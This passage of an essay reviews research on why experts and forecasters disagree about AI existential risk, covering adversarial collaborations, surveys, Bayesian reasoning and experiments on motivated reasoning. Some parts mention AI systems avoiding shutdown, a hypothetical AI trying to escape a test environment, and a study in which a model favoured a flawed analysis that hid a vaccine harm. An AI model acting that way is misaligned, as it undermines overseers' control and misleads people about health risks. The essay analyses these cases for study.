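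People worried about AI risk can be accused of motivated reasoning because, if AI might end humanity, those working to prevent it have the most important job in history. Many have also found friends and colleagues through the cause, and could lose standing among them by changing their minds. Some are paid by organizations whose donors give because they think the danger is real, so, like the engineers, they have an income at stake.

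All of these motives are plausible, and Kunda's review includes experiments that resemble some of them. In one, students who expected to date one of three people watched a recorded discussion among the three. They paid more attention to their future date than to the other two, remembered more about that person, liked them more, and rated their personality more favorably. Having a stake in the outcome made the students both better informed and more biased, and the same may be true of many people who work on AI, whether they build it or try to make it safe.

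Other research suggests that people who freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad effects often change their attitudes so that the choice looks better. For this reason, an AI engineer could come to see AI as safer, while someone who has given up a good career to campaign against AI, and would hate to think that they did it for nothing, could come to see it as more dangerous.

The wish behind motivated reasoning can be as general as wanting to look forward to a pleasant future. William McGuire found in 1960 that people who had become convinced that an event was likely also came to see it as more desirable, presumably because of this wish. On this account, believing that AI is inevitable would make a person like it more. Cowen holds roughly this belief and views AI favorably, but his essay doesn't show which opinion he formed first.

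The evidence for the influence of group loyalty is more recent and better than the evidence discussed above. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, political allegiance moved participants' answers by 9 points, even though nobody's salary depended on gun control or taxes. If the same holds for AI, a person's friends could matter as much as their employer. This applies to both sides, because engineers also value the good opinion of their colleagues and friends. Group loyalty also complicates Kunda's finding that people think more carefully when they expect to justify themselves. Participants in those experiments had no reason to prefer one answer over another, but someone who has to justify a view of AI to people who already share it does.

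### Why the accusations are so hard to check

These stories about self-interest can explain almost any behavior, so what someone says about AI risk is not, by itself, evidence that self-interest led them to say it. If the head of an AI company says that the risk is small, critics can say that he is protecting his sales. If he says that AI could cause human extinction, they can say that he is advertising how powerful his product is, or hoping for regulations that smaller competitors can't afford.

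The same goes for people who are worried about AI risk. It is unpleasant to believe that you and your children may soon die, and someone who believed whatever felt best would surely believe something else. A critic who still attributes the belief to motivated reasoning has to claim that the sense of purpose and good company that come with it outweigh the dread. That may be true for some people, but the critic is guessing how strongly someone else feels both.

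A match between people's jobs and their beliefs doesn't show that the job shaped the belief either. People who think AI is promising go and build it, and people who think it is dangerous look for work on making it safe, so the belief could lead to the job. The AI researchers in the German survey may have seen less risk than the public partly because worried people avoid the field. The survey provides no evidence on whether funding or friendship makes people more afraid of AI. Until someone separates these possibilities, the allegations against both sides are best treated as untested.

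A good study would ask applicants to AI companies and AI safety organizations how likely they think a catastrophe is, then ask them again a year later. The applicants who narrowly missed getting a job would be a natural comparison group, since they had much the same views and abilities as those hired. If only the people who got the jobs moved toward their employers' opinion, the job would be the likely cause.

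Even this result could reflect what people learn at work rather than what they want. To separate the two, researchers could relabel the skin cream table as the results of a safety measure for AI systems, with columns headed "harmful answers decreased" and "harmful answers increased", and switch the headings for half of the participants. Knowing more about AI wouldn't explain misreading a table of four numbers. If engineers made more mistakes when the table showed that the safety measure failed, and safety campaigners made more when it showed that the measure worked, there would finally be some evidence that what people want from AI affects how they reason about it.

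## What studies of disagreement about AI show directly

A few researchers have studied disagreement about AI directly. The most thorough attempt grew out of a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI specialists and superforecasters in the tournament discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, compared with about 2% for the median superforecaster. Readers of the results, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly engaged with the arguments.

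### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and much more time. The study was an adversarial collaboration, like the one on political rigidity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

The institute recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk and could question experts. Both sides argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent in which they summarized each other's views. The median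 skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

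Even at the end, every skeptic gave a lower figure than every member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the skeptics were responsible for little of this change. Three of the six said they changed their minds because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

So little movement may not be unique to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers asked said an adversarial collaboration had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

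### Could each side explain the other?

To check whether the skeptics and the concerned group had misunderstood each other, the institute asked participants at the end for the three best arguments on each side. Each group's account of the other's case mostly matched what the other group said.

The concerned group's own list included the argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that this argument was missing from the skeptics' version of the list. The skeptics were more likely to attribute a different argument to the concerned group, that people should be very careful about extreme dangers even when they are unlikely.

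The skeptics thought their opponents were arguing for caution by default, just in case, but at least some of those opponents expected disaster by default unless a lot went right. This is only a hint, because the survey answer behind the missing argument came from a single participant, although others in the concerned group said much the same in discussions.

### What would change their minds

Another possibility is that the two sides expect different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events would eventually settle the disagreement. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 developments that might change people's minds by 2030, and participants forecast 33 of the most promising.

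One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Yael and Blake. Yael, who was concerned, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 22.9%. Her estimate would rise to 30.5% if testers found these abilities and fall to 19.4% if they didn't. Blake, a skeptic, would stay at about 0.2% either way. Finding the abilities would therefore widen the gap between them, and not finding them would narrow it because Yael would become less concerned. When the two results are weighted by how likely Yael and Blake think each is, the expected gap is only about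 one percentage point smaller than the current 22.7.

The skeptics' apparent stubbornness is partly a matter of arithmetic. If you think the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, you can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that you will soon put it at 1% or more, because your estimate today would then have to be higher than 0.1%. The median skeptic did say the METR result would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Skeptics generally wanted a demonstration, which they didn't expect to get, rather than another theoretical argument.

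The two sides also trusted different people. If at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the danger, the concerned group would become much less worried. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question wouldn't change their own estimates at all. Both groups would pay close attention if their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people would expect their peers to have learned something important, though it could also be conformity.

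### Similar fears, centuries apart

The groups agreed more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (90% for the median skeptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). They also gave fairly similar odds that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. These are the medians:

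| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The columns don't add up because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.)

Participants estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median estimate was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the skeptics. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how soon this will happen. The rest is largely about whether advanced AI would develop goals that give it a reason to kill people. The skeptics thought such goals were possible but no more likely than many others.

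Not all the skeptics wanted AI development to go ahead. One called a 1% risk high. Another said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance. The study compares people's forecasts, so it can explain a disagreement about what to do only to the extent that the disagreement depends on those forecasts.

### Default-success and default-failure

The last explanation the institute considered was that the groups differ in how they see the world, not just AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will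 kill off a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years or that this species will survive alongside something smarter.

A concerned participant with the alias Teshi called the two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose two people agree that five independent things each have a 50% chance of going well. The default-success thinker believes extinction requires all five to go badly, so they multiply five halves and get a 3% chance of extinction. The default-failure thinker believes survival requires all five to go well, so they get a 3% chance of survival and a 97% chance of extinction.

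This is direct evidence that people on the two sides of the AI debate have different default beliefs. It doesn't show where those beliefs came from or whether either side's are unreasonable.

Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same event, but they did not always divide by group. The institute asked how the danger would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Six of the eleven concerned participants would find it reassuring. Some forecasters argued that it would show that people can control very powerful AI. If each side simply interpreted every event to suit its own view, you would expect the concerned group to find such growth alarming.

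### What 22 people can show

Given the lack of agreement, Rosenberg and colleagues ask how much people's beliefs depend on arguments, and how much on worldviews they can't easily put into words or on "non-epistemic" factors, which have nothing to do with whether a belief is true. They cite Kunda's work on motivated reasoning as an example, but they raise this only as a possibility and didn't test it.

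The Forecasting Research Institute also noticed that the skeptics were better at meeting deadlines and spent more time on each question, so they may be more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. With eleven people on each side, a personality difference would have to reach about *d* = 0.89 to be statistically significant, so a study this small would miss most real differences.

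The selection of participants is a bigger problem. The institute picked people who disagreed strongly and could argue well, so they may not resemble other skeptics or other people concerned about AI. Most of the skeptics were generalist forecasters, while all the concerned participants were specialists. The apparent difference between two opinions about AI could therefore be a difference between two occupations. Superforecasters made their reputations mostly on questions that close within a year or two, and over such short periods, predicting little change is usually correct. They may have applied the same habit to questions about 2100.

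The concerned group's greater trust in long theoretical arguments may also have a simple explanation. Another commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, whereas people who expect no break can just point to the record. On this view, the concerned group makes long arguments because it has the burden of proof, whether or not its members like that kind of argument.

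### Reasons given on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, in which many AI researchers and executives have given long interviews. Unlike an adversarial collaboration, this method didn't require the participants' time. Two models independently identified each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had any reservations about 196 of them.

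The team sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other speakers. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The team looked for the root disagreements in these pairs, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. If people disagreed equally about everything they mentioned, the two columns below would be the same. (Definitions make up the small remainder.)

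| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about what causes what or what will happen. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a failure. The method can also detect conflicts over values, which accounted for a third of all disagreements in the debate about AI companions.

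Across all the AI topics, pessimistic conclusions also rested on more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue more thoroughly. That fits the idea that people who predict a break with history accept the burden of proof, though the difference is small.

### Why stated reasons can't reveal a hidden bias

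Two podcast guests could argue in identical words that AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, even if one has studied the question for years and the other owns shares in an AI company and went looking for a reason not to worry. On Kunda's account, motivated reasoning should produce a respectable argument. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning people express need not match the private reasoning behind their opinions.

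The guests in the table disagreed mostly about things nobody can check yet. You would expect that with or without motivated reasoning, so this pattern doesn't show whether it played a part either.

Defaults are also easy to miss in a transcript. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can *guarantee* permanent control of a superintelligence, while LeCun concludes that the dangers are *manageable*. They disagree partly about how much safety the builders have to show, which isn't one of the five types of premise. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one supporting premise unsaid and the models had to fill it in. Speakers were especially likely to leave out values and definitions, presumably because these seemed obvious, and a default probably seems just as obvious to the person who holds it.

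To detect a hidden influence, researchers have to change something and see whether people's answers change, as Kahan and colleagues did when they swapped the headings on a table.

### Does knowing more make people worry more?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that they can't. These views were related to opinions about whether and when to build advanced AI. Agreement with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" averaged 3.4 out of 5 among people who wanted AI that outdoes the best human scientists to arrive soon, and 1.8 among those who never wanted it built.

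Experts' answers also varied with their familiarity with AI safety. "Scalable oversight" means methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew the term fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Many of the experts hadn't come across basic ideas in AI safety, and Field suggests that some of their skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

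That may be true of some, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about one central concept and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that view. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers who did came from the same fellowship program as Field.

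Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Participants' opinions hardly changed, and the study did not detect an effect of the warnings. Unfamiliarity is an even weaker explanation for the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views.

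Newcomers may be easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares had co-written the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and gave the talk. Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Before and after this hour, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but the changes depended on how much people already knew:

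| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the talk, people who knew little were about as worried as people who knew a lot, which you wouldn't expect from Field's survey. Afterward, they were more worried. So unfamiliarity doesn't always make people skeptical. It may make them easier to persuade in either direction, but the study can't show this because no audience heard an equally good talk by a skeptic.

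The study has other serious limits. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and may have felt pressure to agree with it. The median answer before the talk was "roughly a coin flip", which people may also choose when they have no idea. As in the headline experiments, nobody checked whether the effect lasted. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour.

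### Have the two sides moved as AI advanced?

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel that answers questions about AI every month. Its experts disagree with one another, but they are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to uncertainty within each expert's answers.

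The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from summer 2025 with forecasts from April and May 2026. Panelists predicted how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them roughly in half. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

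In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems reached that level in 2025.

But the scale measures how important respondents think AI will be, not how dangerous. Superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's importance, yet they were the most optimistic group in the 2026 survey. 70% of them expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration similarly expected powerful AI this century but doubted that it would cause an existential catastrophe. Neither survey shows whether such skeptics see more danger now than they did in 2023.

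Some of the best-known forecasters who worry about AI have moved their timelines both later and earlier. *A visualization of changing AI timelines* (2026) tracks forecasts by researchers at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027". Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic all moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier in 2026.

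So people on both sides do change their forecasts in response to evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that either side believes only what it wants to. It is less clear whether they also change their defaults, since a person can raise their estimate of AI's power every year and still insist that the other side has to prove its case. The institute could test this by asking its panelists each year who should carry the burden of proof and checking whether their answers change along with their forecasts.

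### An experiment on defaults

None of these studies gave both sides the same statement of ignorance and varied only the default. A study that did could first ask people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Everyone would then read that experts can't say whether a planned AI system would be safe, and that no more evidence will arrive before the decision. Researchers would tell one group that the law allows the system unless a regulator shows serious danger, tell another that the law forbids it unless the developer shows that it is safe, and tell a third nothing about the law. Everyone would then say whether the system should go ahead.

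If people adopt whatever default they are given, most of the risk-concerned and most of the risk-skeptical should answer yes in the first group and no in the second. If people bring their own defaults, the two sides should disagree whatever the law says, and the third group, which is given no default, would show which one each side uses. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2 would take around 400 people in each group, and comparing the two sides within a group would take more.

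The researchers should also ask everyone again how likely a catastrophe is. The law determines who has to prove what, but it provides no new information about the system. If people's estimates still changed with the law, they would be treating a rule about what to do as evidence about what will happen.

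## When opposite conclusions need no bias

Two people can look at the same weak evidence about AI, reason from it correctly, and still disagree because they believed different things before they saw it. This is the main alternative to every psychological explanation of the split, since it doesn't require either side to be biased.

### One rule, two starting points

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to change a probability when evidence comes in. It is simplest with odds. A 20% chance of catastrophe means odds of 1 to 4, since catastrophe is a quarter as likely as no catastrophe. To update, you multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing this evidence if AI is dangerous divided by the chance of seeing it if AI is safe:

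new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The estimate a person starts from is their prior. Take a skeptic with a prior of 0.1% and a concerned person with a prior of 20%, roughly the medians in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Suppose all they learn is that experts can't say how AI will turn out. If experts would be just as likely to admit this whether AI was dangerous or safe, the ratio is 1, and both people should stay exactly where they were. (You could object that engineers who don't understand a system are less likely to control it, which would put the ratio a little above 1.)

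Suppose they see evidence that is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The skeptic's odds go from 1 to 999 up to 3 to 999, or about 0.3%. The concerned person's odds go from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 4, or 43%. Both tripled their odds, yet the gap between their estimates grew from 20 percentage points to 43. Someone who saw only the final figures might accuse the skeptic of ignoring the evidence, although the skeptic's estimate has tripled.

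More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring them together:

| Independent findings, each 3 to 1 for danger | Skeptic | Concerned person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 43% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 87% |
| 5 | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 69% | 99.8% |

Seven such findings would be hard to get when nobody has built the technology yet. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* argues more generally that someone who starts close to a false belief and follows Bayes' rule will find it hard to abandon, though enough evidence will eventually change their mind. People may have to make decisions about AI long before they have that much evidence.

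Different priors explain why the two sides continue to disagree, but not how the disagreement began. People can apply Bayes' rule correctly whether they start from the record of past inventions or from the fate of species that met a smarter one. They would also update a prior in the same way whether it came from years of study, from thinking of only two outcomes, or from a dislike of technology companies.

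### Evidence that drives people apart

In that example, both people's beliefs moved in the same direction. Psychologists have often seen people move in opposite directions after reading the same thing, each becoming surer of what they already believed. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that whether this is irrational depends on what else the two people disagree about, though many psychologists have called it irrational.

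Their simplest example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is, so he concludes the opposite. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. If they had agreed about who was playing white, they would have agreed about how likely this position was under each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule would have moved their beliefs in the same direction, however different their priors.

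In a 1991 study, Scott Plous found a similar pattern. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more certain that it isn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns even in a safe plant, and taken the containment as a sign that the safeguards work. Opponents may have thought that a safe plant wouldn't break down at all.

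An AI version, with invented numbers, shows how this works. A lab reports that one of its systems tried to get out of a test environment and that the safeguards stopped it. Both of our people agree on how likely such a report would be in each of four cases:

| | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems often fail, but someone contains the failure | 60% | 20% |
| Safe systems rarely fail in the first place | 20% | 60% |

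The skeptic is 90% sure that the top row describes the world, and the concerned person is 90% sure of the bottom row. For the skeptic, the chance of seeing the report is 56% if AI is safe (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%) and 24% if it is dangerous, so their estimate of the probability that AI is dangerous falls from 0.1% to 0.04%. For the concerned person, the chance is 24% if AI is safe and 56% if it is dangerous, so their estimate rises from 20% to 37%.

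Jern and colleagues claim only that the older studies can't rule out this kind of reasoning, not that people in them used it. To test whether people can reason this way, they gave 417 people a medical puzzle. Participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, said which of two classes of disease a patient probably had, and then saw two test results that contradicted each other. For some, the chart made one result look like an error, so correct reasoning should have made them more certain of their first answer. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of this group became more certain, compared with 22% of a control group. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain. The researchers fairly call this "qualified support", since people moved in the right direction more often than chance would explain, but many didn't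 follow the rule.

This defense of polarization is limited because, on standard Bayesian assumptions, your present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates you expect to hold later. You therefore can't rationally foresee which way you will move, as the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*. The concerned person who goes up to 37% after the lab's report must come down to about 13%, on average, if no such report arrives. If they would have found a year without one just as alarming, they weren't following the rule.

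Real people can often foresee which way their beliefs will move. Dorst's essay *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* says one reason is ideological sorting, in which people end up among others who think as they do. For example, an engineer might join an AI company knowing that a year there will make them less worried about AI, while someone else might join a safety campaign expecting to become more worried. Dorst thinks such predictable drift can still be rational, but he has to give up the standard Bayesian assumptions to argue this.

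### When absence of evidence counts

"AI is safe, because it hasn't caused a catastrophe" and "AI is dangerous, because no one has proved it safe" are both arguments from ignorance, which infer a claim from a lack of evidence against it. Scientists routinely accept some arguments of this kind, such as "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects." Textbooks usually list them as fallacies, with examples such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) concluded that the textbook examples are weak rather than invalid.

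The strength of an argument from missing evidence depends mainly on sensitivity, the chance that a test would have found the thing if it were there. A large drug trial would probably have turned up a common side effect, so finding none is informative. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, use sensitivity to explain why it is a weak argument to say that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them. Nobody has a test that would reliably detect ghosts, and most people think ghosts are unlikely to begin with.

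Apply this to the missing catastrophe. Someone who starts at 20% should ask how likely it is that dangerous AI would have caused a catastrophe by now:

| Chance that dangerous AI would already have caused a catastrophe | Estimate after seeing none |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |

If only systems that outperform humans at nearly everything are dangerous, the danger has not been tested yet, and the top row applies. If danger grows gradually with capability, the years so far have tested it, and the absence of catastrophes should be somewhat reassuring. Looking for smaller accidents would be a more sensitive test, because on the gradual view they should happen before catastrophes do.

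"No one has proved AI safe, so it is dangerous" has the same form as the argument about ghosts. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, explain when such arguments work. For example, you ask whether Smith is coming to the office picnic, and the organizer replies that Smith hasn't said he isn't. You can conclude that Smith is coming if everyone has answered the invitation, but you learn nothing if nobody has answered yet.

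How much the lack of a safety proof should raise an estimate of catastrophe depends on how likely it is that a proof would exist by now if AI were safe. If that chance is 2%, the missing proof raises a 20% estimate to 20.3%, and if it is 90%, to 71%. If Zvi Mowshowitz is right that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, the lack of a proof is no evidence of danger, though it could still be a reason to wait.

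Most people seem to judge these arguments by their content. In one experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rated short arguments on topics such as the dangers of cloning, from 0 (not convincing) to 10. A reliable source raised the average from 3.2 to 5.6, while positive and negative arguments averaged nearly the same (4.5 and 4.3). In another experiment, 72 students gave arguments of the ghost type an average of 3.4. The average was 6.2 for the argument that a book must be on the shelf because the library catalogue doesn't list it as missing.

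For AI, both slogans are weak evidence unless you assume something about what would have happened by now. Without that assumption, the skeptic should stay near 0.1% and the concerned person near 20%.

### A low bar for a large danger

People who say that no one has proved AI safe may mean, without estimating a probability, that so much is at stake that even a small chance of disaster deserves a response. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends this view in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

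Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on which error would be worse, as it already does in medicine and law. An emergency room treats many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing one heart attack is so harmful. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Wrongly dismissing the risk of extinction would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it, so Price puts the burden on those who want to set the worry aside. His main target is a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday.

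As a rough upper limit on acceptable risk, Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He calls this very crude, and a risk per flight is an odd measure for a risk to the whole species. Still, a skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% is ten thousand times over that limit. Even the lowest estimate in the adversarial collaboration, 0.0001%, is ten times the limit. The one-in-30-million figure that members of the public gave after seeing examples of rare events is below it.

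The usual objection is that with a bar this low, anyone could stop any project by describing a terrible enough result. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets your money by making a claim so enormous that even a tiny chance of its being true seems to justify paying. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general, and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

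That answers the objection only for someone who trusts those experts. It also leaves out the dangers of waiting. Cowen argues that AI could help against other existential risks, and that possibility clears a low bar too. Once catastrophes from building and from waiting both clear the bar, you have to compare how likely they are. Price wants institutions to take the risk seriously and the research community to deal with immediate and long-term harms together, but he doesn't call for a halt.

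His principle concerns what to do, and it leaves the probability where it was. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe. It is worth taking if

chance of catastrophe > cost of the precaution ÷ cost of the catastrophe

If the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as taking the precaution, the precaution is worth taking only when the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, so someone who estimates it at 0.1% should do without. If the catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the same person should take the precaution, even though their estimate hasn't changed. Similarly, a doctor can admit every patient with chest pain without believing that they are all having heart attacks. The risk-concerned would be wrong to raise their estimate because the stakes are high, and the risk-skeptical make the reverse mistake when they treat "probably false"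 as "safe to ignore".

### Telling a wish from a prior

Because people can differ this much without bias, it is hard to show that bias caused a disagreement. The political scientist Andrew Little set out the difficulty formally in 2025, and *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) builds on his analysis. Someone who gives a claim a high probability because they want it to be true will respond to new information much like someone who has good earlier evidence for it. Two skeptics might both put the chance that AI is dangerous at 0.1%, one after years of study and the other because the alternative is unbearable. Evidence that is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not will move both to about 0.3%.

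Standard experiments have difficulty distinguishing bias from reasonable inference. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) examined the two most common designs. In one, researchers describe a study with identical methods as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute a policy to one party or the other. Both designs change what people have reason to believe as well as what they would like to believe, because it can be sensible to doubt a surprising result or trust your own party's judgment. *Reasoning about climate change* concludes that a link between political identity and judgment is not positive evidence of motivated reasoning if it disappears once researchers account for prior beliefs. The large replication with the skin cream table did account for prior beliefs, and most of the political bias remained.

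Better designs test for a response that no prior could produce, for example by giving people information with a known correct response. In an experiment by Michael Thaler, participants first give an estimate that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that may or may not be truthful then tells them which it is. Because they considered both equally likely, the message is no evidence of whether the source is truthful, yet they tend to trust the source more when they like the message.

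Little and Nunnari's own design tests for motivated reasoning by varying the order in which people receive information. Order doesn't change the final beliefs of someone who follows Bayes' rule, but a fact that gives someone a motive can affect how they read everything after it. The researchers asked 1,500 Democrats and Republicans about real ballot measures. People learned which party's politicians backed a measure either before or after they read a reason for or against it. Party endorsements moved people more than twice as much as a favorable reason did, but the order made no difference. The study therefore found that people trust their party, but it found no sign of motivated reasoning.

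A second study randomly assigned people to argue for or against a measure. The two sides ended up about 7 points apart in how likely they were to vote for it when they learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12 points apart when they knew it beforehand. Knowing which side you have to defend seems to change what you take from the evidence. People who write columns, run campaigns or debate AI on podcasts nearly always know their side beforehand, so the result may apply better to them than to their audiences.

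Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now accept that a clean test has to vary the motive itself. This study also meets that requirement, since participants' employers and friends had no influence on which side they argued.

Another design reverses which method of analysis gives the welcome answer. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) used it on AI systems, which analyzed invented health records to find out whether alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination causes cancer. The records were the same under either label. One dataset contained a real harm that a flawed analysis hid, and another contained no harm, but the same flawed analysis made one appear. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the flawed analysis in 66% of the vaccine runs when it hid the harm, and in none when it would have made the vaccine look harmful. A belief that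 vaccines need a different kind of analysis would not explain this, because it should have led to the same choice both times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the flawed analysis. Researchers could give people the same task with data on AI safety, though it would show only that people protect what they already believe, not that they wish it were true.

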